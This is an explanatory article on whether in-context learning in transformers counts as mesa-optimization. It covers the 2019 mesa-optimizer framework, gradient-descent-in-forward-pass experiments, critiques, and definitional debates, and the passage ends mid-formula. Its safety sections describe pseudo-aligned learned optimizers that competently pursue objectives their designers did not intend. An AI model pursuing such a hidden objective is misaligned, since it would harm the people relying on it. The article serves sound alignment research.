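# Is in-context learning a genuine case of mesa-optimization?

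## What the claim says: mesa-optimizers and learning from a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to get better at a task from examples in its input, without any change to the model itself. The idea became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3 as a "few-shot learner", meaning that a few examples in the prompt improved its answers. The term "mesa-optimization" comes from AI safety research and means that training has produced a model that runs an optimization process of its own. Since late 2022, several researchers have argued that in-context learning is a case of mesa-optimization. They claim that at least some trained networks fit a small model to the examples in the prompt, using a procedure close to the one that trained the networks.

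The question matters to safety researchers because a model with its own optimization process could pursue an objective its designers did not choose. Much of the early discussion of that risk rested on theory and analogy. If in-context learning qualifies as mesa-optimization, researchers have an actual example to study. Whether it qualifies depends partly on what happens inside the network and partly on how mesa-optimization is defined.

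### Learning from a prompt

Suppose someone gives a language model a short quiz on the capitals of France, England and Spain, with the right answer after each question (Paris, London, Madrid). The quiz ends with the same question about Germany, unanswered, and the model continues with "Berlin". The prompt comes from *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post points out that the question about Germany, on its own, has several reasonable continuations. One is another quiz question, such as one about the capital of Sweden, because language models are trained to predict what text comes next and questions often come in lists. The three answered questions make "Berlin" the likely continuation.

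In-context learning makes no permanent change to the model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer after another, and the last layer produces the model's prediction. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it involves both weights and activations. Weights are the parameters of the layers. Training sets them, and after training they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate results, including the token vectors. They differ from prompt to prompt, so any improvement from in-context learning must come through them.

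Training usually works by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on some training data, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In-context learning, as *Context Collapse* (2026) defines it, doesn't update the weights. Whatever the model learns from the three answered questions must therefore be stored in its activations.

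The part of a transformer that moves information between tokens is the attention layer. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v for that token. The product of token i's query with token j's key determines how much token i draws on token j. A function called the softmax converts these products into positive shares that add up to one, and the layer then adds to token i's vector a weighted sum of the values:

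Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ

The matrices stay fixed, but the shares depend on the prompt, so a frozen network can treat the same final question differently after different examples. Much of the mathematical work on in-context learning uses linear self-attention, a simplified version that leaves out the softmax and weights the values by the raw products.

That work also tends to replace quiz questions with numbers. A prompt might contain the pairs (−1, −2.31), (−0.8, −1.848) and (0.2, 0.462), followed by the number 0.6. The correct completion is 1.386. Least squares fits a linear model y = wx to such pairs by choosing the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Here the sum is zero at w = 2.31, but with noisy data some error would remain even at the best w.

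Both prompts count as in-context learning, but the capital of Germany appears many times in a language model's training data, so the quiz examples mostly serve to identify the task. The number 2.31 comes from the prompt alone. *Context Collapse* distinguishes two main explanations of how transformers use such examples. In one, the forward pass imitates gradient descent. In the other, the model performs a form of Bayesian inference, working out which hidden task probably generated the examples. The claim about mesa-optimization grew out of the gradient descent explanation.

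### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through candidates, such as possible outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Learning algorithms are optimizers because they search over possible parameter values, and so are planning algorithms that search over possible plans. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The prefix "mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer tunes the training process from one level above, while a mesa-optimizer is one level below, produced by that process. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself, because of the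 algorithm it runs, and not a smaller agent inside it.

Their best-known illustration is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle well but does not search for anything. A human designer did the searching earlier, when looking for a tool that would do the job. On this view, most image classifiers are similar. Training has optimized them to make few errors, but they generally do not search for anything when they label a picture. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and good results do not prove that it is one.

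Hubinger defended this choice on the podcast AXRP. He argued that two models can behave identically on all the training data, one by searching and the other by applying a bundle of heuristics, and then behave quite differently on new inputs. He also wanted to be able to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. That likelihood depends on things like how simple the internal mechanism is, so nobody can estimate it without some idea of what the mechanism looks like. So even when a transformer gives excellent answers to regression prompts, deciding whether it is an optimizer requires evidence about how it computes them.

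Three objectives need to be kept apart. The base objective is the loss that the training process, called the base optimizer, minimizes. The mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training found that worked well on the training data. The behavioral objective is the one a system appears to pursue from outside. Formally, it is the objective that a perfect method of inferring goals from behavior would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in this sense, which is to behave exactly as it does, and knowing that objective is of no use.

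Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy, though they caution that it won't survive intense scrutiny. Evolution selects organisms for genetic fitness, and this produced human brains, which plan and pursue goals. Most of those goals aren't about spreading one's genes, and some people decide to have no children. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, the brain is the mesa-optimizer, and their objectives clearly differ.

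The same thing could happen in a trained network without anyone noticing. For example, a designer might train an agent to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red would produce the same scores, so nobody could tell the two objectives apart from the training data. If the designer then puts the agent into mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may fail to get anywhere. It may go to the blue doors, which Hubinger and colleagues call robust alignment. Or it may make its way efficiently to the red objects, which they call pseudo-alignment because the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it.

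"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers actually wanted. Pseudo-alignment is dangerous mainly because the agent remains competent in new mazes but does not pursue the intended goal there, and an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal does more damage than one that is merely confused.

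Hubinger and colleagues also offered a reason to expect search in some trained models and not in others. Let the training tasks come in N varieties, each of which needs its own solution, and measure optimization power in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to build a model that can supply x bits of search by itself when it runs, and it must spread the rest over all N varieties. Each variety then receives

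(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows the first term shrinks, whereas x keeps its full value, because the model directs all of its own search at the task in front of it. With enough variety, training does better by building a searcher than by storing solutions. The authors describe this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications. Still, regression prompts come close to its extreme case. If researchers draw a new w for every prompt, the network almost never meets the same problem twice, and a stock of ready answers is of little help.

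### The claim

In 2019 this framework had no clear example. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and thought that producing one in a system of the time would probably take an artificial set-up. The closest existing work seemed to them to be meta-learning, where researchers train a network on many different tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones by itself.

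In December 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues released *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They trained small transformers on regression prompts of the kind shown above and reported that, within a forward pass, the networks closely matched gradient descent on a squared error. They wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* quotes a more cautious version of their abstract, in which trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass". Most of the disagreement since then has been about whether implementing gradient descent in this way is enough to make a transformer a mesa-optimizer.

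In the 2019 terminology, the base optimizer is gradient descent on the transformer's weights, and the base objective is the squared error of its predictions, averaged over many training prompts. The claim is that the trained transformer is a mesa-optimizer. It would be searching over values of w, the coefficients of a small linear model that exists only in its activations, and its mesa-objective would be the squared error on the examples in the current prompt. The claim has some plausibility because each layer of a transformer updates the activations, which is similar in form to the way gradient descent improves a guess through a series of small updates.

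The reaction on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of AI safety, was stronger than the paper's own claims. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a post there that summarizes the results, quotes the commenter davidad, who called them "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The post's author was more interested in how mesa-optimization works than in whether it exists. In the author's view, earlier work on networks that learn to do reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) had already shown mesa-optimization, and the new finding was that some of it seems to work by something like gradient descent.

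The claim has a narrow version, about small transformers trained on regression, and a broad version, about in-context learning in large language models. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* describes the disappointment of a reader who hoped to learn how GPT uses examples but found small networks, usually with a single layer, that researchers had trained specifically to do regression from a prompt. GPT's developers trained it to predict text, and in-context learning was a by-product. Evidence for the narrow claim therefore makes the broad one more credible but does not establish it. Researchers have also moved some way beyond the linear case. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify examples by a variant of gradient descent, and *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026), which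 cites the 2019 framework, deals with nonlinear relationships.

### What would have to be true

Five conditions come up in arguments over the claim. The 2019 definition includes only the first two, and some defenders of the claim rely on it alone. The other three come from later critics or from the concern about safety.

1. There has to be a search. The forward pass must work through candidates, here values of w, toward better ones, as opposed to applying a fixed rule that happens to give good answers. This condition is in the 2019 definition.

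2. The network has to contain an explicit objective. Something in it must represent the squared error, or whatever else it minimizes, and the search must use that representation to tell better candidates from worse. This too is in the 2019 definition, and together with the demand for a search it rules out the bottle cap.

3. The inner objective has to be distinct from the training loss. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that optimizes an objective "other than the training objective". That is a later addition. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly allow for mesa-optimizers whose objective agrees with the base objective everywhere, and call them robustly aligned. A difference between the objectives matters for the risk, since without one there is nothing to misalign.

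4. The search has to be retargetable, meaning that a small change to one part would set the same procedure to work on a different objective. This condition comes from a critic, the commenter nostalgebraist, whose reply appears in the LessWrong post. If an optimizer need not be able to take on a new objective, he argued, then any program at all is an optimizer, because one can always pick a function that reaches its maximum when the program does what it does.

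5. Behavior has to follow the inner objective on new inputs. The definition does not include this, but the safety concern depends on it. On AXRP Hubinger gave the example of a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If it gets lost, its ability has not carried over, and there is little sign of any objective at work. If it finds its way, to the exit or to the arrow, the place where it ends up is evidence of what it was searching for. The corresponding test for an in-context learner is a prompt unlike any in its training, where it might go on minimizing squared error or might simply stop giving sensible answers.

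## Gradient descent inside a forward pass: the model case

The claim that a transformer can be a mesa-optimizer rests on the fact that one layer of linear self-attention, with suitable weights, gives the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on a small regression problem. This can be shown by hand with a little algebra. Whether training produces such weights is a harder question that needs experiments.

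### One gradient step by hand

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3. The model to fit is y = wx, the slope w starts at 0, and the loss is half the summed squared error:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

Its derivative is (w − 2)·1 + (2w − 4)·2, or 5w − 10. At w = 0 the derivative is −10. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts 0.1 × (−10) from w, so w becomes 1 and the prediction for the input 3 becomes 3. At w = 1 the derivative is −5, so a second step moves w to 1.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 2, the least-squares slope, which gives the correct prediction, 6.

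Linear self-attention gets to the same place by another route. Let each example's key be its x and its value be its y, and let the query be 3. The layer multiplies each value by the product of key and query and adds up the results. If its weights include a scaling factor of 0.1, the output is

0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 3

The two calculations agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first computes the slope, 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1, and then multiplies it by 3. The attention layer multiplies by 3 inside the sum, so the slope never appears as a separate number. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) makes this point about earlier trained models, which predict the answer to the query without outputting the fitted coefficients. The task in the 2025 paper is to output the coefficients.

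If the slope isn't stored anywhere, a second layer needs some other way to continue from the first. In the conference version of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) update the data instead of the slope. A slope of 1 leaves errors of 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2 on the two examples. Fitting a new slope to these errors, starting from zero, has the same effect as continuing from 1. So the first layer replaces the targets 2 and 4 with 1 and 2, and the second layer adds 0.1 × (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5 to the prediction.

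| Layers | Targets left to fit | Implied slope | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Limit | 0 and 0 | 2 | 6 |

This arrangement suits a transformer, whose layers update token vectors. In the general construction, each token holds an input and its target side by side. The key and query matrices pick out the input, the value matrix computes the starting model's error on that example, and a final matrix multiplies by the step size. When inputs have several dimensions, w becomes a list of coefficients and the product of key and query becomes an inner product.

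The step size is part of the weights and therefore the same for every prompt. A step size of 0.2 would have reached the right slope in one step here. But if the examples had been (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same step size would have taken the slope to 8. Training can therefore only find a step size that works well on average.

### What training produces

In their main experiment, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear self-attention on regression prompts. Each prompt had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs, and the targets came from a new random linear model without noise. For comparison, they built a second layer by hand with the gradient descent weights and searched for the step size that gave it the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

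On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer had the same loss as the handmade one and made almost the same predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the layers' input sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes when the query changes slightly. For a linear predictor, these sensitivities are the fitted coefficients, so the coefficients can be compared even though neither layer represents them explicitly. The cosine similarity between the two sets, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, was close to 1.

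Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, as the authors acknowledge, so they also examined the weights. They corrected for differences in scale that don't affect what the layer computes, then averaged the trained weights with the handmade ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two original layers. They also applied both original layers up to 50 times in a row, although the trained layer had run only once at a time in training. Both diverged at first, but when they multiplied every update by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily. This is good evidence that the trained layer contains an update rule that works repeatedly, and not just a formula that gives the right answer once.

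Later proofs help explain the close match. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves the result in its title for a single layer of linear self-attention. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes a result of this kind for inputs from a Gaussian distribution. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result. According to the summary in *Context Collapse*, the best such layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which takes larger steps in some directions than in others. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no direction needs different treatment, so this reduces to ordinary gradient descent.

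The proofs also make the one-layer experiment less surprising. A single linear layer can't compute much, and the best thing it can compute on these prompts is a gradient step. Networks with more layers can compute more, so their behavior is more informative.

### Where the match loosens

With more than one layer, trained networks do better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that used the same linear layer twice, and its loss fell below that of two ordinary gradient steps. Its coefficients also became less similar to those of gradient descent as training went on. A modified algorithm that they call GD++ fitted much better. In GD++ each layer also changes the inputs:

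x ← x − γXXᵀx

Here X is the matrix whose columns are the inputs in the prompt, and γ is a single number. The change shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the squares of the inputs sum to 8 along one direction and to 1 along another. Plain gradient descent must keep its steps small enough for the first direction, so it makes slow progress along the second. GD++ multiplies the inputs by 0.2 along the first direction and by 0.9 along the second. The sums of squares become 0.32 and 0.81, which are much closer together, so the next layer can use a step size that works for both directions.

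GD++ also closely matched a network with five different layers, using a step size and γ tuned separately for each layer, or ten adjustable numbers in total. The weight-averaging test no longer worked for this network, at least with the simple correction for scale.

Standard transformer components weaken the match further. According to the appendices of *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), the preprint of the same paper, a single softmax attention head can't match the loss of one gradient step. When key-query products are small, the softmax is roughly a constant plus the product, and the constant adds an unwanted offset. Two heads do much better because one can subtract the other's offset, and the trained weights do very nearly this. They still match gradient descent less exactly than linear attention does. LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector, also raised the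 loss and reduced the agreement, probably because it discards information about the size of the inputs and targets.

The main experiments also simplified the task by putting each input and its target into the same token. In ordinary text, a question and its answer occupy different tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated inputs from targets, a two-layer network learned to match one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer became highly sensitive to the neighboring token shortly before the loss dropped. The researchers took this as a sign that the first layer was copying each target next to its input, which left only the second layer to perform the gradient step.

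The result also extends beyond straight lines. A transformer block also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. With an MLP in front of the attention layer, the model learned to fit sine waves from ten points. It behaved much like a linear model trained with one gradient step on the features the MLP computed.

### The AI Safety Tokyo critique

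The post with the quiz about capitals praises the one-layer experiment but doubts that it means much. For a linear model, one gradient step is a linear map, and so is one layer of linear attention. Linear maps form a small class, so it is hardly surprising that one can represent the other.

Once the examples are fixed, the last step of the layer's calculation is to multiply the query by a constant matrix, and many procedures end that way. But the layer first has to compute that matrix from the products of the examples' inputs and targets. This is the part that counts as learning, and a fixed linear map from query to prediction couldn't do it.

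Still, the objection points to a real weakness of the one-layer case. The sum 2·1·3 + 4·2·3 weights each target by how similar its input is to the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and it requires no optimization. According to the preprint's appendices, the equivalence holds for one layer but breaks down in deeper networks, where later layers correct the errors left by earlier ones. If so, the case for gradient descent depends mainly on networks with several layers, which plain gradient descent fails to describe.

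The AI Safety Tokyo author had never come across GD++ and suspected that von Oswald and colleagues had searched for an algorithm that fitted their results. This complaint matters because each adjustable number makes a good fit easier to get. The author also wondered why, if GD++ works better, it appeared in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

In this construction, a layer changes the inputs and the targets at the same time, so only a later layer can benefit from the improved inputs, and a one-layer network has no later layer. γ is also less free than it looks. The authors worked out which values would best even out the inputs for several prompt lengths, and the values in trained networks were close to these. For prompts with 25 examples, the trained value was 0.099. Ahn and colleagues' theorem gives an independent reason to expect some form of preconditioning.

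The remaining complaint is that the researchers chose GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to fit. Which of the two a network runs hardly matters for the question of mesa-optimization, because both reduce the squared error on the examples. (Whether the network represents that error explicitly is a separate question.) The critique is stronger on standard architectures, where the similarity to gradient descent stays below 1 even after training. The post treats "almost 1" as a failure to show that the models are the same. That is a strict standard for an approximate algorithm, but the gap does rule out the claim that these networks implement gradient descent exactly.

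### Learning from next-token prediction alone

Unlike language models, all of these networks were trained directly to learn from examples in a prompt. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised October 2024), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues therefore trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence.

The sequences came from simulated dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus noise. Each sequence had its own random matrix. A one-dimensional example is the sequence 1, 2, 4, where each number is twice the one before. To predict the next number, a model could turn the sequence into the training pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), fit a slope to them, and apply that slope to 4. These are the same pairs as in the worked example, but here the network has to construct them itself because they aren't marked as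 inputs and targets.

The first layer appears to perform token binding, which means that a token's vector comes to hold the previous observation as well as its own. Researchers tested for this with probes, linear models fit to a network's activations to find out what information they contain. After training, a probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output. The layer's attention also fell almost entirely on the current and previous tokens.

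A variation of the task tested the theory more specifically. In some systems the network could observe only part of the state, so a single observation wasn't enough to predict the next one. The theory implies that the first layer should then bind together several past observations, and the probes did recover observations from further back.

Once the pairs exist, the rest of the network can start fitting them. To study this fitting separately, the authors trained linear attention networks on tokens that were already bound. A single layer again learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper networks are more complicated because of causal masking, the rule that a token can use only itself and earlier tokens. Under this rule, stacking gradient steps gives a biased procedure. *Beyond the Black Box* describes it as online gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks, which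 may fail to reach the best solution.

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore proposed a different algorithm for deep networks. Most of its layers prepare the inputs, and a single gradient step at the end completes the fit. The worked example shows why this is possible. The least-squares slope is 10/5, where 10 is the sum of the products of inputs and targets and 5 is the sum of the squared inputs. The prediction for an input of 3 is therefore 10 × (3/5). Linear attention can't divide, but it can approach 3/5 by repeated multiplication and addition. Starting from z = 0 and repeatedly replacing z with z + 0.1(3 − 5z) gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. Multiplying these by 10 gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, the same predictions as in the table. Their version uses a faster variant of this iteration, so a "step" of their algorithm is not an ordinary gradient step.

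The evidence that trained networks do something like this comes from several directions:

- The weights of deep linear networks turned out to be highly regular. The authors could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and keep nearly the same performance.

- Probes for the next observation became more accurate from layer to layer and with longer sequences. So did probes for the prepared inputs, the quantity that corresponds to z.

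- Networks with k attention layers had almost the same prediction error as k steps of the proposed algorithm. This held for linear networks with six layers, and for standard softmax transformers with three and seven.

The probes for the prepared inputs are the strongest evidence here, because most other methods would have no use for that quantity. The 16 parameters show that the network runs some simple algorithm, but the authors admit that the compressed formula is hard to interpret and that they couldn't connect it exactly to their construction. Better predictions in later layers are weaker evidence, because we would expect them from almost any network trained to predict.

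The comparison between layers and steps responds to the earlier worry about free parameters, because the algorithm's settings were tuned to predict as well as possible, not to resemble the network. The two error curves still nearly coincide. But for these linear systems, regularized least squares (ridge regression) is also the best available predictor, so any good method would end up close to it. The comparison is informative mainly because the agreement holds at intermediate depths, where neither the network nor the algorithm has reached the best solution.

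Another experiment tested whether the gradient-descent account still holds when attention uses a softmax. It replaced individual softmax layers in a trained transformer with linear layers trained to imitate them. From the second layer onward, this made little difference when the observations had enough dimensions. Only the first layer, which does the copying, needed the softmax. This counts against the idea that the later layers just look up the most similar past observation, because such a lookup relies on the softmax being far from linear.

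Finally, they built a new kind of attention layer, the mesa-layer, that solves the least-squares problem exactly. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than any other model in the study, including standard transformers with seven layers. We would expect this if standard transformers use their layers to approximate the same solution. They describe the whole system as a toy model of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside such controlled settings.

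### Pretrained language models

The experiments so far are good evidence that small transformers can learn to fit linear models by a gradient-based method. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested from the start that language models might use similar mechanisms, although they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that nobody had shown that language models do this. In their view, the earlier papers established that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent on some tasks, but not that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights.

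One of their arguments compares the handmade weights with real ones. For the token size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in the handmade key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices are far less sparse. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that stored inputs and targets in a different coordinate system could do the same computation with hardly any zeros.

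Shen and colleagues have a better argument based on the order of examples. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order because it adds up their errors. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed noticeably. Some variants of gradient descent process examples one at a time, so they also depend on order, but when they fine-tuned the model with these variants, its outputs varied less across orders than they did with in-context learning. Batch gradient descent is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the result doesn't exclude every algorithm that updates as it processes the examples.

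They also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further. They showed LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples and then left them out of the prompt. On four text classification datasets, the two methods generally led to different accuracy and different rankings of likely next words. In-context learning usually did better. On the news task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of 0.42, and 512 examples raised it only to 0.69.

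This is strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning. It bears less on the narrower idea that a language model fits a small model inside its activations. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, as a guess at where such an inner model might be, and the results still differed. But they couldn't test every part of the network, and an inner model might not correspond to any set of weights that could be fine-tuned. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

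More recent work has come closer to real architectures, but it can prove less about learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) starts from a transformer block, in which an attention layer feeds into an MLP, and shows that the effect of the context on the block's output is always equivalent to a change in the MLP's weights. For example, suppose the MLP begins by multiplying its input by 2, and the context changes that input from 1 to 3, so the result is 6. Without the context, the input would still be 1, but changing the weight from 2 to 6 would give the same result. For full-sized matrices, a formula gives the smallest change in the weights that reproduces the context's effect.

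The equivalence is exact and holds even for untrained networks and prompts without examples, so it can't show that a network is learning. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any sequence of additive changes can take this form, given a suitable loss for each step. The important question is whether the loss measures success at the task. They recover the squared error for linear attention with specially chosen weights, and their experiments with trained networks use linear functions. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to later blocks, to every position in the prompt and to networks with LayerNorm. They too tested it on small regression tasks and left large models for later.

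As of 2026, no one has directly demonstrated that a pretrained language model learns from its prompt by gradient descent. *Beyond the Black Box* calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question. Even for linear regression, the hypothesis that each transformer layer performs one gradient step is "still-debated", according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field.

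## Whether an objective is represented and searched over

Some small transformers at least approximately reduce the squared error on the examples in their prompt. The 2019 definition also requires a search and an explicitly represented objective, but it leaves both requirements fairly loose, so whether in-context learning meets them depends on how strictly we read them.

### Three senses of "explicitly represented"

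On the strictest reading, the network must calculate the loss for several candidates and compare the results. Many chess programs do this when they score positions and choose the move that leads to the best one. For a regression prompt, the network would have to calculate the squared error at several values of w.

A weaker reading requires only an error signal. Gradient descent needs the error on each example (the residual), or at least the gradient that follows from these errors. The errors determine which way to move w, so the procedure never has to combine them into a loss.

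On the weakest reading, the procedure only has to end at the value of w with the smallest squared error. Nothing inside the network has to correspond to the loss or the errors.

The weakest reading, which requires only that a network's output minimize some objective, is too broad. The average of a list of numbers is the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to them, but a program that adds up the numbers and divides by their count doesn't use that fact. Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as the one "actively being used" by the optimizer, and reaching an objective's minimum doesn't show that a network uses that objective.

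The strictest reading of the definition, which requires an optimizer to compare loss values, is too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, but this reading would exclude ordinary gradient descent, the base optimizer, because its updates depend only on the gradient.

That leaves the error signal, which isn't sufficient unless it is part of a search. A thermostat also responds to an error, the difference between the actual and the desired temperature. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Hubinger whether a thermostat might have a behavioral objective but no internal one. Hubinger called it an edge case but thought it was probably a good example. Unlike a learning algorithm, a thermostat has no internal candidate that it improves before it switches on the heating.

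It also matters how the rest of the system uses the signal. Filan described a maze program with a variable called my_utility, which stands for the longest path, and a function called my_maximizer that minimizes. Someone who could read only the names would conclude that the program looks for long paths, but it finds the shortest one. Hubinger replied that the real objective is the negative of the named one. The same problem arises in the worked regression example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the errors at w = 0 are 2 and 4. A network with a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1 and halves the errors, but a network with a step size of −0.1 moves w to −1 and increases them to 3 and 6. A probe that finds the errors in the activations can't distinguish the two networks.

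### What an attention layer computes

The same example shows which quantities a transformer contains if it follows the gradient descent construction. After the first layer, the implied slope is 1 and the errors are 1 and 2. The second layer then takes another gradient step for the query 3.

| Quantity | Value | In the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the two examples | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Products of keys and query | 3 and 6 | Yes |
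| Sum of the errors, weighted by these products | 15 | Yes |
| Change in the prediction | 1.5 | Yes |
| Gradient of the loss | −5 | Only multiplied by the query |
| New slope | 1.5 | Only multiplied by the query |
| Loss before and after the step | 2.5 and 0.625 | No |

Von Oswald and colleagues' proof for sequence prediction has the same structure in higher dimensions. Each term in the layer's sum is the error on one example times an inner product of two inputs. The layer never multiplies an error by itself, which it would have to do to get the squared error, so the construction contains an error signal but no loss value. A larger trained network could calculate the loss somewhere, for instance in its MLPs, but this algorithm would not use it.

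With only one layer, it is doubtful whether the model represents even an error signal. At w = 0 every prediction is zero, so the errors equal the targets, and a layer that multiplies targets by key-query products need not treat them as errors. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) derive linear attention from a different loss, which comes from Hopfield networks, a classic model of associative memory. For the two examples this loss is −(2·w·1 + 4·w·2), or −10w. Its gradient is −10 everywhere, and the gradient of the squared error at w = 0 is also −10, so the first step is the same for both losses. After that, gradient descent on the Hopfield loss would keep adding 1 to the slope at every step, while gradient descent on the squared error would add 0.5 and then less and less.

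A single layer that starts from zero is compatible with at least two objectives, one of which has no minimum. The computation is evidence for squared error in particular only in networks with more layers, where later updates depend on the error remaining after earlier ones.

### Gradient steps as search

A gradient step uses information about alternative values of w without trying them out and keeping the best one. A gradient of −5 at w = 1 means that slightly larger values of w fit the examples better and slightly smaller ones fit worse. Hubinger and colleagues evidently regard this as search, since they count learning algorithms as optimizers. Anyone who denies that gradient descent is search would also have to deny that training a model by gradient descent is search.

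It is less clear that one step counts as search. A one-layer network always starts from the same w and moves to 0.1 times the sum of the products of inputs and targets. This is a fixed formula that doesn't depend on how well an earlier candidate did. In a network with several layers, each layer corrects the errors that remain, so a bad first step leads to a different second step. The definition sets no minimum number of steps, but it seems reasonable to require this kind of feedback. If so, the one-layer transformer, which matches gradient descent most closely, is one of the weakest examples of search.

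Deeper networks raise another difficulty. In the algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues proposed for them, most layers only refine the quantity z, and a single gradient step follows at the end. In the worked example, each refinement changes z to z + 0.1(3 − 5z). This is a search by gradient descent on ½·5z² − 3z, in which each z is a candidate and 3 − 5z is its error.

But the numbers in that expression come only from the inputs and the query. The targets, 2 and 4, enter at the final step. So the part of the algorithm that searches doesn't search over w, and its objective isn't the squared error on the examples. Trained networks seem to combine the two processes. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude from their probes that the networks lower the squared error from layer to layer while also preparing the inputs. If so, the networks do search over w to some extent, but their internal objective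 isn't simply the squared error.

### Closed-form solutions

A network could also find the least-squares slope by division, without search. In the worked example, it would divide 10 by 5. Linear attention can't divide, but standard transformers also contain LayerNorm, which divides the entries of a token's vector by their standard deviation.

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses this to build a transformer with two layers, two heads per layer and only four numbers per token. It fits a line with an intercept, and its prediction for a query u is

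ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

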